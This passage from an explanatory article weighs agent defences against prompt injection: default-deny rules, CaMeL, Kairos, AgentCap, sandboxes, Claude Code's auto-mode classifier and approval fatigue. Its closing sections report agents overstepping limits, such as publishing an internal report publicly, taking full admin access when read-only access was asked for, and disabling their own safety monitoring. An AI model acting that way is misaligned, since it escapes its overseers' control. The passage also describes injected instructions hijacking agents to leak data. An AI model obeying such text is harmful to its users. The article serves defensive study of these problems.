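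Lists of approved websites have a similar gap. A site that programmers need every day may also accept uploads from anyone, so a hijacked agent can use it to send out stolen files. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that any setup which allows outgoing network traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

### What protection costs in completed tasks

GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody attacked it and 50% under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a default-deny rule, in which the agent chose the tools it needed before reading anything from outside and lost access to the rest. Attacks then succeeded 7.5% of the time, and the agent completed 56% of its tasks under attack. An agent that only summarises emails, for example, doesn't need to be able to send them. But the rule fails when an agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. And in 17%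 of the test cases, the tools the task required were also enough for the attack.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone. The other reads outside material but cannot act. Software tracks the origin of each piece of data and blocks actions that break a security policy.

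Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo, all with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Detector that looks for injected text | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent, which writes rules for each task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
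| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing whatever its policy can't vouch for | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos in full | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The last two rows show the drawback of a blanket default-deny rule. Both versions of Kairos release an action immediately if its contents come from trusted sources. The strict version refuses everything else, and it completes half as many tasks as the full version without stopping measurably more attacks.

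The full version holds doubtful actions and lets the agent keep working on a temporary copy of its files, so the defender can see more before deciding whether to allow those actions. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such programs, so the instruction alone is weak evidence of an attack. If the program then tries to send a secret key to a stranger, a second model detects the attempt and discards the program before it reaches the real files.

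Hempel and colleagues tested their own system, Kairos, against rivals, using simulated tools rather than the computer boundary it was designed to guard. When attackers rewrote their injections to beat Kairos, it let 8.8% through with a weaker agent, compared with 52.4% for the same agent with no defense.

The other outstanding result of 2026 came from AgentCap, which cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Task completion under attack fell only from 75.7% to 75.0%. With no attack, the agent completed about seven fewer of the 97 tasks, a drop of 7.2 percentage points. AgentCap checks where recipients come from and, much like the Rule of Two, bars an agent from holding certain pairs of powers at once. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested it against attackers who adapt. They also had the test's task descriptions when they wrote its policies, and few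 companies know so exactly what people will ask an agent to do.

Strict rules seem to offer an especially poor trade-off between security and completed tasks when a system already makes its plan before it reads hostile text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. With the security policy off, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs. Turning it on stopped every attack but cut completed tasks from 66.7% to 37.5%. In *SPA* (2026), strict data-flow rules on a different system reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none, and completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

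The threshold formula shows how dangerous an attack must be to justify that loss. If one task in a thousand meets an attack, SPA's strict rules would lose about 57,000 tasks for each attack they stopped. This could be worthwhile for an agent that controls a company's bank account, but hardly for one that books restaurants. Attackers who study a particular system may succeed more often than those in the test, which would strengthen the case for strict rules.

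CaMeL's heavy losses may also be partly avoidable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found smaller losses with the strongest models. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent whose plan can specify in advance which outside information it will rely on. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

Both of those attacks exploited a request to read a file and make the payment it described. SPA's four failures came from a similar task, and the adaptive attacks that still beat Kairos also targeted users who had told the agent to follow a document. In such cases, the user has authorized the agent to act on an outsider's text. A rule based on where text comes from cannot separate a real bill from a forged one, because both come from the same place. The agent needs other evidence, such as a list of past payees, or it has to ask the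 user.

Blocking an agent's action works better when the system also tells the agent how to continue. *APPA* (2026) tested such a system and recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts, while agents completed 64–77% of their tasks. When the researchers removed the suggested remedies that followed a block, completion on a second set of tasks fell to 35%, with no gain in security. Good restrictions can also help agents complete more tasks, because a hijacked agent often abandons its user's task. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules about data flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 percentage points and cut attack success by 23.7 points. The rules were too strict for Kimi K2.5, a strong model that was already close to perfect, and blocked some of its safe actions.

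Results on AgentDojo probably overstate how well these defences work, because its tasks are fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks, and every defence it tested with GPT-4o sharply reduced the work completed. Kairos did better than most on this benchmark, but it still completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent.

Agents that run shell commands are harder to confine because that one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to such agents and found that neither clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Other versions of these defences might do better, but a list of permitted tools offers little protection if one of them is a shell.

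### What vendors have shipped

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is default-deny when first installed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it starts with network access off and can typically touch only the current project. Its settings determine when it must stop and ask for more access.

Claude Code offers a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the user lists the folders and servers that the agent's commands may reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* cites attacks as a reason for the sandbox, saying that its network limits stop a "prompt-injected Claude" from leaking information or downloading malware. The sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to outside services run directly on the user's computer unless the user isolates the whole program more strongly.

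OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also names prompt injection as the threat. Lockdown Mode removes ways for stolen data to leave a conversation. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off features such as file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT acts on websites. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It remains optional, and OpenAI said at launch that most users didn't need it.

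Meta's Rule of Two is guidance for developers, not a product setting. Meta intends it to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. As of June 2026, Meta had not revised the rule.

These measures fit the claim that exploitation pushes AI toward default-deny policies better than most of the cases so far. The attacks imitate a user's authority, and the vendors cite them as the reason for restricting agents. But users and developers can choose whether to adopt Lockdown Mode and the Rule of Two, and the default for most Claude Code users has become more permissive.

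Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", where a classifier checks actions instead of the user. In late October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems and allows the rest, which is much closer to default-allow than asking about everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that people had largely stopped reading the permission requests.

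### When people approve everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

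A rule that requires permission for every action is default-deny on paper, but by the end of a long session, approval fatigue meant it was letting through about 95% of the commands it was meant to stop. A shop owner with 41 requests to check each morning is more likely to approve the dangerous one unread than an owner with 11.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real programmers. But real users were also avoiding permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. People seem to pay more attention to questions that are rarer and broader. They reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, although many of those rejections are probably about quality rather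 than safety.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, describes the classifier that replaces permission prompts. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the outside material the agent has read, so neither can directly influence its decisions. Its first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions and reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

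| Who or what decided, and on which actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
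| Auto mode, artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, outside stress test | 81% | 19.8% |

The stress test in the last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account. The testers used 128 scenarios that varied how risky an action was and how much it would affect. Auto mode allows some of the missed actions, such as edits to files within a project, without consulting the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of the actions that should have reached it. The test used an older model, but it shows that Anthropic's rates may not hold when an agent's authority is unclear. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

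If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This way, people see fewer questions, and the ones they see are more likely to matter.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, make an honest mistake, obey a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to the first two because its incident log contained examples of them. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project.

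Anthropic says auto mode stopped three dangerous actions inside the company, and these also involved no reported attacker. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to shut down about two thousand groups of running programs. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

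OpenAI gives a related reason for Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. The main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which OpenAI says creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

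Permission rules could therefore become stricter even if nobody ever attacked an agent. Prompt injection and overeager agents also call for different checks. To guard against prompt injection, a designer needs to know where an instruction came from. An overeager agent is acting on a real instruction from the user, so the designer needs to know how much that instruction permits. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved overeager agents. The classifier detected the danger but treated a vague remark, such as a request to "clean up" some proposed changes, as consent to overwrite the project's history.

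For Anthropic's newest models, preventing overstepping may now be a stronger reason to use auto mode than blocking prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, and the average success rate was 0.09% with all permission checks off. Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who targeted any of these newer models directly might do better.
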